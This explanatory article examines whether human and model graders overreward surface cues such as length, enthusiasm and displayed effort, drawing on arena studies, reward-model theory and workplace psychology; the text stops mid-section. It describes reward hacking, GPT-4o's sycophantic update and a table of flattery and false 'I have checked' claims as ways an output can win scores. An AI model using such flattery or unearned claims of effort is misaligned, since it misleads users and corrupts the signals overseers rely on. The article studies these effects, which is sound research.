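# Do graders reward displayed effort and enthusiasm over quality in model outputs?

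## How model outputs are graded and what counts as overrewarding

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to a request, and it can answer almost any request in many different ways. A computer can often check the answer to a sum or a piece of code. It can't check a letter of complaint, a summary or most advice in the same way, so a person or, increasingly, another model has to read the replies and judge them. Whoever or whatever scores an output is its grader. People use graders' scores to rank models against each other, and companies use them to help decide which version to release and as much of the signal for training the next one.

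Surface cues are features of an output that a grader can notice without checking the work, such as length, headings, a warm tone or a claim that everything has been double-checked. A grader notices these within a second or two, while an error may take an hour to find. Overrewarding means giving a higher score for a surface cue when the quality is the same.

### Who grades, and what happens to the grades

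Developers pay raters to compare or score outputs under written instructions. Ordinary users also grade outputs by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by voting on a public "arena". The French Ministry of Culture runs one such arena, compar:IA. As Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The visitor can also add labels such as "complete" or "superficial", and learns which models wrote the answers only afterwards.

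Reward models and LLM judges both grade model outputs. A reward model is typically an LLM trained on preference data to output a single number, the score of a response, instead of text. An LLM judge takes a question, one or more answers and some instructions, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a score or a choice as text.

These graders do not always agree. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares LLM judges with voters on Arena, another public voting site. The voters' choices put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 seventh among nine systems, while judges from Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet lines put it fourth. The gap alone does not show which ranking is right. A judge may favour related models, and the voters are hardly a neutral standard either, since *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes them as a self-selected public with an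 interest in comparing AI.

In April 2025, OpenAI used user feedback both to train an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and to decide whether to release it. The training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a small trial, users seemed to like the updated model, though some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, but began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

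### From comparisons to scores

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, so much grading works by pairwise comparison. To turn a pile of such choices into scores, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between the two scores:

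P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap between scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

An arena needs only one score per model, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes r from features of the text. In the simplest case, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), fitting the model is a logistic regression on the differences between the winner's features and the loser's. A feature that winners tend to have more of gets a positive weight, unless another feature accounts for the difference. The fit is the same whether raters chose the longer answer for its length or because it was right.

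Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. A grader's severity, the tendency to mark everything low or high, therefore doesn't affect a comparison, but a preference for long answers does, because it raises the longer answer's score relative to the other's.

In training, the developer adjusts the policy (the model being trained) to write higher-scoring outputs and penalizes it for moving too far from its starting version. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving the work.

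### A definition of overrewarding

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus noise. The same split works for any grader, and the bias term is easier to handle cue by cue:

score = quality + Σ (weight × surface cue) + noise

Quality is how well the output does what the task asks. Each cue is a number, such as the answer's length in hundreds of words, or 1 if the answer claims careful checking and 0 if not. A cue's weight is how many points this grader adds per unit of the cue. Noise is whatever makes the same grader score the same answer differently on another day. A grader overrewards a cue when the cue's weight is above zero with quality held fixed.

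Suppose a claim to have checked the answer has a weight of 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If two answers are equally good, the one with the claim wins 62% of the time. If the answer without the claim is better by 0.5, each wins half the time. The weight is therefore also the amount of quality that the cue can make up for.

A plain sum is a simplification. A claim of care might help a weak answer more than a strong one, or impress novices and annoy experts, and then no single weight describes it. The average over many outputs still has a clear meaning. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define it for reward models as the expected change in reward from changing one attribute of a response and leaving all else alone:

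average effect = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Here X is the prompt, Y(1) the response with the attribute, Y(0) the same response without it, R the reward, and E the average over prompts and responses.

### When leaning on a cue is good judgement

A positive weight is not necessarily a mistake by the grader. Suppose 60% of thorough-looking answers to some kind of question are correct, compared with 40% of brief ones, and a grader must choose between one of each without being able to check either. When exactly one answer is correct, it is the thorough-looking one 69% of the time (0.36 against 0.16), so choosing that one is the best the grader can do. If the grader instead works through both answers and establishes which is correct, those percentages add no information, and a bonus for thoroughness can only do harm.

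Most real grading falls in between. If the grader's check is right nine times in ten, a thorough-looking answer that passes has a 93% chance of being correct, and a brief one that passes has an 86% chance. The check has narrowed the gap from 20 points to 7, so the bonus for looking thorough should shrink too.

A test that holds quality fixed will show a positive weight on displayed effort both for graders who could not check the answers and for graders who checked but rewarded thoroughness anyway. The difference hardly matters for a ranking, since brief, correct answers rank lower either way, but it matters for the remedy. Time, tools or a reference answer will help a grader who could not check, but not one who already knew which answer was right.

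The psychologist Egon Brunswik gave this problem a general form, the lens model, in which people judge what they cannot observe directly through cues that they can. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, use the example of a tourist who guesses the heights of skyscrapers from the number of floors and from the buildings nearby. Each cue has an ecological validity, which is how well it tracks the true height, and a utilization, which is how much weight the tourist gives it. The match between guesses and true heights is the tourist's achievement. In the usual mathematical version, both the truth and the judgement are weighted sums of the same cues:

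truth = Σ (validity weight × cue) + error

judgement = Σ (utilization weight × cue) + error

A grader judges the quality of an output from cues, which include its thoroughness and anything the grader has learned by checking it. After a complete check, thoroughness adds no information about quality, so any weight the grader gives it is excessive. Without a check, some reliance on thoroughness is justified, and the error is only the weight beyond what its validity as a cue supports.

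People can learn how much weight to give each cue if they find out how accurate their guesses were. Scholten and colleagues cite Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis of 86 lens-model studies, in which participants in such learning tasks reached high achievement, though they applied their own rules inconsistently. Before they have this experience, people rely more on salient cues than on valid ones. Arena voters find out which models they compared but not which answer was correct, which is a reason to expect salient cues to keep influencing them.

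*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) applies the same analysis to models. Five LLMs decided old credit applications, and the study estimated from their decisions how heavily each model weighted each fact about the applicant. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad risks, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants a good risk and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%, but their accuracy was similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%. Two graders with the same accuracy may rely on quite different cues, so checking accuracy alone can miss a cue that is overrewarded.

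### When warmth or detail is part of the quality

All this assumes that quality can be separated from surface. A frightened patient may be better off with a kind answer and a beginner with a long one, so for them warmth and detail are part of the quality. There is some evidence that people see it this way. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counts the themes in two collections of human comments on AI. Tone came up in 25.5% of the records from PRISM, a survey of what people value in AI models, but in only 3.6% of those from HelpSteer 2, where annotators gave reasons for preferring particular answers. People often mention tone when describing what they want in general, then, but seldom when explaining a choice between two answers. The counts don't show whether tone mattered little to the annotators' choices or influenced them without their noticing.

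Experimenters can design tests that account for this objection. One way is to ask for a grade on correctness alone, where a warm sentence should not raise the score. If the warm version still scores higher, the grader shows a halo effect, in which one impression spreads into scores on separate criteria. Another way is to add a cue that no user has reason to want, such as a false claim of having checked the figures or a citation to a book that does not exist. On tasks with a definite answer, experimenters can also check whether the cue makes graders pick the wrong one.

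Whether a feature should count toward a grade depends on what the grade is for. Chen and colleagues make this point about how an answer arrives on screen, which is a confound in a ranking of the text that models write but belongs in the score in a ranking of the service that users experience. The same holds for warmth. A developer who wants warmth can score it as a separate criterion with its own weight, and it should then not affect the accuracy score.

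### Three kinds of evidence

The cleanest way to hold quality fixed is to grade a matched pair, two versions of one output that differ only in a surface cue. Since both have the same quality, the difference in score estimates how much weight the grader gives the cue. Comparing existing answers with and without the cue doesn't isolate its effect, because those answers may differ in other ways. Reber and colleagues imagine a dataset in which the negative-sounding texts also have more typos. A reward model that penalizes typos but ignores sentiment would then seem to reward cheerfulness.

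Experimenters often have an LLM write the second version, but the LLM also corrects typos and tidies the formatting, and these changes can also affect the reward. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite twice, once to change the attribute and once to change it back, and compare the two rewrites, so that both versions have been tidied. This method gives a correct average effect for the attribute if the incidental changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward is additive and doesn't depend on the attribute.

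Which answer gets the cue also matters, because rewarding a cue causes wrong verdicts only when the worse answer has it, and punishing it does so only when the better answer has it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested emotional tones, from cheerful to fearful, on both better and worse answers. They tested LLM judges and also typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%, which a test on worse answers alone could have missed. Because graders sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt is the same, they also sent each original prompt twice and counted only the changes beyond those that repetition produced.

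Matched pairs cannot show how often a cue occurs in practice, or whether graders react to it in ordinary work as they do in a test. Natural experiments can help with the second question because chance varies the cue during ordinary use. When a question came up again on compar:IA, the site randomly showed either a new answer, which appeared gradually, or a stored one, which appeared almost at once. Chen and colleagues found that, among answers to the same question, instant display reduced the chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. They also followed 265 stored texts that had been shown both ways. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once, and voters were 7 percentage points more likely to call them incorrect in the instant version. Users may reasonably prefer one display to another, but the speed of display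 does not affect whether an answer is correct.

The random assignment changed how answers were delivered but not their length or tone. Ten questions accounted for 62% of the answers, and many of the questions were as simple as asking for the capital of France. It is also unclear from the votes whether visitors gave credit for visible work or just read the text more attentively as it appeared.

In a regression on about 137,000 observed votes from compar:IA, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (*What Wins a Vote?*, 2026) added differences in presentation to the Bradley-Terry model, alongside the two models' scores. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise its chance in an even contest from 50% to 54%. The increase in odds was 11% when the regression also included length and language. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116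 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

These adjustments, however, do not include a measure of quality. Bold text may sway voters, or better answers may be better organised and use more of it, and a control for length may discount completeness along with padding. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with capability benchmarks, but this did not settle the question. The raw ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability, and the ranking adjusted for formatting correlated at 0.703, a difference well within the margin of error. They conclude that separating the two explanations requires varying the presentation while holding the content fixed.

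The same caution applies to simpler measures of association. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an LLM mark which of two answers showed more of a given trait, then measured how far those marks agreed with human votes, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. In data from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Confidence was associated with winning about as strongly as correctness was, but correct answers may well be the more confident ones, so the figures don't show whether confidence itself won any votes.

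## What workplace research found about effort, enthusiasm and self-promotion in performance ratings

Like people who grade model outputs, supervisors and job interviewers score work they cannot fully check. Psychologists have measured for decades what sways these scores, and their results suggest which surface cues will earn credit in model outputs and when.

They call the behaviour impression management, which covers anything people do to shape how others see them. It can be honest or deceptive, and people often do it without noticing. In 1982 the psychologists Edward Jones and Thane Pittman sorted it into five tactics, according to the image a person is after. Debus, Ingold and colleagues (2024), in *Reaching the Top?*, use the same list:

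- Ingratiation: flattering people, agreeing with them or doing them favours, to seem likeable.
- Self-promotion: talking up one's abilities and achievements, to seem competent.
- Exemplification: visibly doing more than the job requires, to seem dedicated.
- Intimidation: making threats or showing anger, to seem dangerous to cross.
- Supplication: advertising one's weaknesses, to seem in need of help.

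Displaying effort is a tactic called exemplification. Enthusiasm is not listed as a separate tactic. Enthusiasm for the work looks like dedication, so it fits mostly under exemplification, while enthusiasm for the boss's ideas is closer to ingratiation. Confident claims about one's own work are self-promotion.

### How much the tactics raise ratings

Most of this research reports a correlation, r, between how much people use a tactic and the ratings they receive. An r of 0 means no relation, and an r of 1 means a perfect one. If both measures follow a bell curve, an r of .25 means that someone who uses a tactic more than most people do has a 58% chance of an above-average rating, compared with 50% if r were 0.

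Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, pooled 42 correlations between impression management tactics and ratings from 18 articles, covering 8,635 people. They divided the tactics into self-focused ones, which people mostly use to appear competent, and other-focused ones, such as flattery and agreement, which people use to be liked. Self-focused tactics correlated at .24 with interview ratings and .18 with job performance ratings. Other-focused tactics correlated at .17 with interview ratings and .25 with job performance ratings. All four figures are corrected upward for measurement error, and the uncorrected ones range from .11 to .23.

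Peck and Levashina attribute the pattern to what the rater already knows. An interviewer has just met the candidate and has little to check the candidate's account of their abilities against. A supervisor has watched the employee work for months, so boasting adds nothing and may annoy the supervisor, but flattery can still make the supervisor like the employee more.

The evidence for this is stronger for flattery than for boasting. The .18 for self-focused tactics on the job is not statistically significant, but it comes from only six samples, and its 95% confidence interval, from −.04 to .39, includes the .24 found in interviews. The figure for other-focused tactics on the job is much more precise. About nine-tenths of the people behind it appear to come from one sample, but the three smaller samples give a similar result, .28. Peck and Levashina give no separate figure for displayed effort,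 because they grouped exemplification with self-promotion, intimidation and supplication as self-focused tactics.

The earlier meta-analyses that Peck and Levashina report all found positive correlations, but their sizes varied. In structured interviews, where every candidate answers the same questions, Levashina and colleagues (2014) found correlations with interview ratings of .26 for self-promotion and .13 for other-focused tactics. Barrick and colleagues (2009) found that impression management in interviews correlated at .47 with interview ratings and .15 with job performance. Higgins and colleagues (2003) found that ingratiation correlated with work outcomes at .33 in laboratory studies and .21 in the field.

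Peck and Levashina found that self-focused tactics had a larger effect in the laboratory (.28) than in the field (.16), but other-focused tactics had a slightly larger effect in the field. Barrick and colleagues also found slightly larger effects in the field. A larger effect in the laboratory would make sense, because an interviewer who has to work with the new hire has a reason to listen to the answers that a student scoring a mock interview lacks. Someone paid to compare chatbot answers also has little at stake in each verdict, but this research doesn't settle how much that matters.

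Impression management also correlated more strongly with interview ratings when the rater was the person the candidate was trying to impress. The correlation was .27 when the interviewer gave the rating and .11, which is not statistically significant, when an observer did. Peck and Levashina had considered whether asking questions and listening would help an interviewer see through the tactics or leave them too busy to separate the tactics from the substance. The results favour the second possibility, although only eight samples used observers. A chatbot user who votes on a reply that praises their question is in the interviewer's position, and should be more susceptible to the praise than a paid annotator or an LLM judge who reads the exchange afterwards as an observer.

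Candidates already in the labour market used the tactics about as often as students did, but the correlation with interview ratings was .36 for them and .15 for students. Peck and Levashina suggest that impression management may be a skill that people learn. If so, the average effect among employees is a poor guide to what a policy could achieve, because a policy gets a great deal of practice in training.

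### Does a better rating mean better work?

None of these correlations controls for the quality of the work. People who flatter their supervisors may also be pleasant and cooperative colleagues, and people who talk about their achievements may have achieved more. To tell whether raters reward the impression or the work, researchers need a measure of the work that does not depend on the rater's opinion.

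*Self-monitoring and job performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Moser, Ebner and colleagues, examined whether job performance is related to self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to suit the people around one. People who do this a lot tend to be good at making an impression. Across 35 samples, self-monitoring correlated with job performance at .12. The correlation appeared in supervisors' ratings but not in outcome measures, which record what people achieved. It also appeared in ratings of contextual performance, such as helping colleagues and volunteering, but not in ratings of task performance, the core duties of the job.

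Moser and colleagues conclude that self-monitoring has more to do with style than with substance. If self-monitors did better work, the outcome measures should show it. But self-monitors may instead be more helpful to colleagues, which a supervisor would notice and an outcome measure such as sales would not capture. The link with contextual performance fits either explanation. Moser and colleagues describe the differences between types of measure as modest and the remaining variation between studies as considerable. The correlation is also small, since r = .12 raises a 50% chance of an above-average rating to about 54%.

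Researchers could make the same comparison for model outputs by scoring each answer twice, once by a grader's opinion and once by a check that ignores presentation, such as running the code. If a cue such as displayed enthusiasm predicts the grader's opinion but not the result of the check, graders are probably overrewarding it.

### Enthusiasm as a promise of effort

Experiments can come closer to holding the work fixed. Cho and Jiang (2021), in *If You Do What You Love, Will The Money Follow?*, studied people with a calling, who see their work as fulfilling and as a contribution to a better world. In a long-running survey of people who left Wisconsin high schools in 1957, those with a calling earned more than those who worked mainly for money. They may simply have worked harder, so Cho and Jiang also ran an experiment.

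Jiang describes the experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *The Pursuit of Purpose May Be Harming Your Organisation*. The 372 participants watched a recorded call between an employee, Sam, and a colleague, then decided as Sam's manager how much of a $1,000 bonus to give him. In one version Sam conveyed that his work was a calling by saying he would be fine with never retiring, and in the other he said he was looking forward to retirement. He received $675 on average in the first version and $630 in the second. Participants also rated his performance and commitment higher in the first version, although a panel of researchers who study work attitudes judged the two versions comparable on both.

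The $45 difference is modest. In a control version, Sam revealed no particular attitude to work and received $556, less than even the Sam who was looking forward to retirement. Some of the benefit may come from saying something personal at all.

In *Passion Penalizes Women and Advantages (Unexceptional) Men in High-Potential Designations*, He, Jachimowicz and Moore (2024) asked what evaluators infer from passion. They first analysed a talent review at an engineering company, where managers decided which of 786 strong performers had high potential. Each extra point for passion, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 12-percentage-point higher chance of being designated high potential, after controlling for past performance. But the company had told managers to assess passion, which it defined partly as going the extra mile, so managers who gave credit for it may have been following instructions.

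In the experiment, 1,366 people with managerial experience saw an employee's performance scores and then a video of the employee, played by an actor, describing a successful project. In the passionate version, the actor was animated and said the project's subject, access to healthcare, was personally meaningful. In the control version, the actor praised the team's planning instead. Participants gave the top rating for potential to 39% of the passionate employees and 29% of the others.

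He and colleagues argue that evaluators take passion as a sign of future diligence. When participants explained why they had given the top rating to a man with good but not outstanding scores, 13% mentioned diligence if he had shown passion and 2% if he had not. Passion did not have this effect for outstanding performers, whom participants expected to be hard-working anyway. Across all the employees, the average effect of passion on diligence ratings was small and not statistically significant, so diligence is at best part of the explanation.

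The evidence for the gender difference in the title is uneven. Among employees with good but not outstanding scores, passion raised the man's chance of the top rating from 23% to 36% and the woman's from 20% to 27%, and only the man's gain was statistically significant. Neither study found that passion's effect depended significantly on the combination of gender and performance. The evidence was clearer that participants judged passion more appropriate than the control behaviour in the man but less appropriate in the woman. Raters apparently give enthusiasm full credit only when it fits their expectations.

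Raters also differ in how much they reward passion. Jachimowicz, Wihler and Galinsky (2021), in *My Boss' Passion Matters as Much as My Own*, asked employees and their supervisors how far they had succeeded in pursuing a passion through their work. In both 106 employee-supervisor pairs from various American organisations and a sample of 321 employees at a financial company, passionate employees received better ratings only if their supervisors were passionate too. At the financial company, each extra point on the seven-point passion scale went with 1.3 more rating points under a passionate supervisor, but with no reliable difference under a less passionate one. The standard deviation of ratings there was about 8 points. The researchers found no such pattern for employees' enjoyment of their tasks, which is harder for others to see.

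A third study gave 205 people a description of Mark, a software developer, and told all of them that his performance was in the top half. They rated him higher if the description presented him as passionate, and more passionate raters gave the passionate Mark higher ratings. The experiment varied Mark's passion at random but only measured the raters' own, so something else about passionate raters could explain why they responded more to his. The unpassionate Mark was also described as less passionate than he wished to be, which may have lowered his rating. Jachimowicz and colleagues say it remains unclear whether passionate employees perform better.

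Employees can display effort just by being seen at work, which is known as face time. Kimberly Elsbach, Daniel Cable and Jeffrey Sherman reported in 2010 that observers tended to think of people they saw at work during normal hours as responsible and dependable, and of people they saw there in the evening or at weekends as committed and dedicated. The observers did not need to know what the people were doing. The closest equivalent in a model output is a long record of steps that a grader notices but doesn't read. However, the researchers studied impressions of character, not scores for a piece of work.

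### When tactics backfire

Impression management works less well when it is obvious. Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a larger one on liking. Both effects depended on the tactic and on how transparent it seemed. Flattery works only if it seems sincere, and it seems less sincere the more often someone uses it and the more they stand to gain.

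Tactics can also undermine each other. Someone who combines intimidation and supplication with the three positive tactics projects conflicting images, and supplication alone can make a person look lazy. Debus and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which students saw classmates who used all five tactics heavily as less desirable teammates than those who used few of them or only the positive ones.

Using few tactics may be the better strategy in the long run. In Debus and colleagues' first study, of 237 employees, people who made little use of any tactic had the highest salaries and the most promotions. In their second, of 268 employees, supervisors gave the best recommendations for raises and other rewards to people who used the three positive tactics, and the second-best to people who used few tactics of any kind. Impression management may affect one supervisor's opinion more than a whole career,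 because a salary reflects many decisions over years. Another explanation may be that people who are already well paid feel less need to impress anyone.

### What happened when AI made effort cheap to display

A display of effort can be informative even when the effort itself is useless. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that if an act is easier for able people than for others, able people will do more of it, and employers can learn something from who does it. A cover letter tailored to the details of a job is this kind of signal as long as it takes time to write.

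Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how AI affected this signal on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs. An LLM scored more than 1.6 million applications for coding work from 0 to 18 on how well they engaged with the job post, and click records showed how long applicants took between opening the post and applying. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, applicants who spent longer wrote more tailored letters, and those with more tailored letters were more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star review. Employers favored tailored letters, with one standard deviation more tailoring improving an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. They placed no measurable value on good grammar and a professional tone, which an applicant can get right once and reuse in every letter.

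In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. Its letters scored 11.9 for tailoring on average, versus 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT, and those that applicants spent more time on tended to score lower. By 2024 tailoring no longer reliably predicted whether a job would earn five stars. The time an applicant spent still predicted it, but employers could no longer infer that time from the letter. They now valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring at $14.85, less than before.

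Employers cut the weight they gave to tailored letters by 42%, which may have been too little. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation more tailored went with a roughly 5 percentage point higher chance of a five-star job. In 2024 the difference was about 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the lens model's terms, the cue's validity seems to have fallen further than its utilization, which would mean employers were still overrewarding tailored letters. However, the 2024 estimate comes from only 1,659 hires and is also compatible with a much smaller loss of validity.

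Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written applications to estimate the effect of losing that signal altogether. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the months around the tool's launch on the same site and measured tailoring by the overlap in wording between letter and job post. The link between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the applicant weakened by 52%, and by more among employers who had hired recently. Employers could not see who had used the tool. The link weakened by 70% for letters written with it and by 36% for letters written without it, so applicants who tailored their own letters also benefited less from doing so. Employers instead gave 22% more weight to applicants' reputations when deciding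 whom to contact. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool appeared, so the tool may not account for all of these changes.

Language models have always been able to display effort easily. A model can write "I have checked every figure" whether or not it has checked them, so a grader who kept this in mind would give the sentence almost no weight. Within months, employers on Freelancer.com began giving less weight to the effort shown in letters, but they could see whether the people they hired did the job, and they could turn to reputation when letters stopped being informative. A rater of anonymous answers usually has neither kind of information. A reward model is at a further disadvantage because the weight it gives to a cue doesn't change until someone retrains it.

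### From employees to model outputs

A supervisor usually knows the employee, while a grader usually sees a single anonymous text. Grading is therefore more like a job interview, and self-promotion should work better on graders than on supervisors. But interviewers and managers are partly predicting how someone will behave, so enthusiasm may be fair evidence of future effort. An enthusiastic tone does not improve a finished answer, and only a user who plans to continue the conversation has reason to care what the model will do next.

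Much of the evidence on passion also comes from faces, voices and gestures. Text can convey enthusiasm only through words and punctuation, so it may convey less of it. Several of the explanations don't apply to model graders, because an LLM judge has no boss to answer to and no favour to return. Model graders may still reward the same cues, because they learn from text that people wrote and often from choices that people made, but studies of supervisors can't show whether they do. The table's predictions about model graders are therefore less certain than those about people.

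| Tactic | Counterpart in a model output | Expected effect on human graders | Expected effect on model graders | Should shrink when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingratiation | Praise for the question, agreement with the user's opinion | Higher scores from the user who receives the praise, little change from other raters | Higher scores from reward models trained on users' votes, little change from LLM judges | The grader is not the person addressed, or the praise is obviously routine |
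| Self-promotion | Claims that the answer is expert or complete, a confident tone | Higher scores | Higher scores | The grader can check the answer or knows the model's record |
| Exemplification | Long displays of work, claims of careful checking | Higher scores | Higher scores, with no decline over time unless developers retrain the grader | Graders learn which answers were right and find that the display does not predict it |
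| Enthusiasm for the task | Eager openings, exclamation marks, statements of interest in the topic | Slightly higher scores on average, with large differences between raters | Slightly higher scores if the training data came from raters who like enthusiasm | The tone does not suit the request, or the answer is plainly excellent without it |
| Intimidation | Scolding, or warnings out of proportion to the risk | Lower scores | Lower scores or no change | The danger is real and the warning useful |
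| Supplication | Repeated apologies, pleas of being only an AI | Lower scores | Lower scores or no change | The admitted limits are real and matter to the user |
| Many tactics at once | Flattery, boasts and claims of effort in the same answer | Smaller gains than the separate effects would suggest, or a loss | Gains that add up, unless the training data penalized the combination | Graders see many such answers and come to recognize the pattern |

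## Visible effort and human graders

Workplace researchers could rarely hold the work constant, since an employee who looks dedicated may also get more done. Psychologists who study art and services can do this more easily, by showing everyone the same poem or list of flights and changing only what people see or believe about the effort behind it.

### The effort heuristic

In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) asked people to rate a poem, telling some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. They ran similar experiments with paintings, which had supposedly taken 4 or 26 hours, and with medieval arms and armour. In each experiment, people gave higher ratings when they believed the work had taken longer. The researchers concluded that when people can't easily tell how good something is, they judge it by the effort it seems to have taken, and called this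 the effort heuristic. In the armour experiment, people relied on it more when the quality was harder to judge.

Judging work by the effort behind it is a reasonable rule of thumb. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025), a review of research on how people judge art, points out that a painting or book usually gets better the longer its maker works on it, although a good idea sometimes comes quickly. In the lens model's terms, hours of work are a cue with some validity. But people who rate a poem higher because they hear it took 18 hours are still overrewarding effort, since the poem itself is the same.

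The evidence for the heuristic is less solid than its fame suggests. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated two of the experiments by Kruger and colleagues. The result for paintings held up, but the result for the poem did not appear in a sample from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A revised attempt at the poem experiment on Prolific, a similar site, gave mixed results. The poem result matters more here because a chatbot's answer is more like a poem than a painting.

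Part of the unevenness may come from what people believe about the task. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, exposed some participants to the idea that good art takes effort and others to the idea that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred high quality from high effort. In a second experiment, they changed only whether they asked first about the quality of the work or the talent of the artist, and this determined whether participants made the inference. Cho and Schwarz conclude that people form a rule about effort on the spot, from whatever theory the task brings to mind, rather than applying a fixed one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, report an "effort-derogation effect" in judgements of everyday drawings, so people can apparently also infer low quality from high effort.

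If this is right, whether graders reward a model for seeming to work hard depends on what they think good answers require. A grader who believes that good answers come from careful reasoning will treat signs of work as evidence of quality, while one who thinks of the model as a kind of search engine may not. Asking graders how thorough an answer is before asking how good it is might also suggest to them that good answers take effort. Cho and Schwarz studied judgements of art, so applying their findings to model outputs is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

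### The labor illusion

*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) tested whether people value a service more when its website shows its work on screen. Users of such a website can see the work displayed, whereas a poem's reader has to trust a claim about how long it took to write.

They built a mock travel site on which 266 people searched for the same trip and got the same flights at the same prices. Some got the results at once. Others waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a progress bar alone or the bar with a running list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Participants then rated the value of the service on a 7-point scale, answering questions such as whether it was high quality and whether they would want to use it. The average rating was 5.36 among people who saw the running list and 4.96 among those who saw only the bar. Longer waits tended to lower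 the ratings with or without the list, and the list helped about equally at every length of wait.

In a second experiment, 118 people used two competing sites that returned identical results, one instantly and the other after 30 or 60 seconds. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it with a 30-second wait and 63% with a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it with the 30-second wait and 23% with the 60-second wait. This design is close to a chatbot arena, where the voter also sees both results and picks one.

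Buell and Norton tested whether the running display worked simply by informing people that the site was doing a lot. Before a 30-second wait with a plain bar, they showed some people a message that the site was preparing to search 100 sites, along with a list of them. These people later guessed that it had searched 53 sites on average, while those who had watched the running display guessed 28. Yet the people who saw the message valued the service less, at 4.49 against 5.13. People who got neither the message nor the display gave it 3.82, so announcing the work in advance had about half the benefit of showing it. With instant results, the announcement made no significant difference.

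A fourth experiment varied how much work the site did, having it search either 3 or 36 sites in the same 30 seconds. The 116 participants noticed the difference, but it had no significant effect on how they valued the service. Displaying the work did have a significant effect, raising the average from 4.46 to 4.89. The evidence that the amount of work doesn't matter is somewhat weaker than the evidence that the display does. The display raised the average by 0.69 points with 36 sites but by only 0.21 with 3, and the smaller gain is not statistically significant. The difference between the two gains is not significant either, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a real one.

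Buell and Norton attribute the effect to gratitude. People who see the work feel that the company has made an effort for them, and think better of it in return. Their measures of perceived effort, gratitude and value are linked in this order, but participants answered all the questions in one sitting, and one of the gratitude questions was how positive they felt toward the company. Anyone who liked the site for any reason would probably have scored it high on everything. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, found something similar with human staff. Customers who could observe the process thought the employees were working harder, appreciated them more and valued the service more.

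If graders reward visible effort out of gratitude, a user who asked the question should respond to it more strongly than a paid annotator, since the work was done for the user. Interviewers likewise respond more to impression management than observers do. But everyone in Buell and Norton's experiments rated a service they had just used, so the experiments don't show whether bystanders would respond less.

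### The same answer, streamed or all at once

Chatbots already show their work in a way, because the answer appears on the screen as the model writes it. Engineers adopted this method, called streaming, so that users could start reading sooner. A cost-saving measure let Chen and colleagues compare instant answers with streamed ones on compar:IA.

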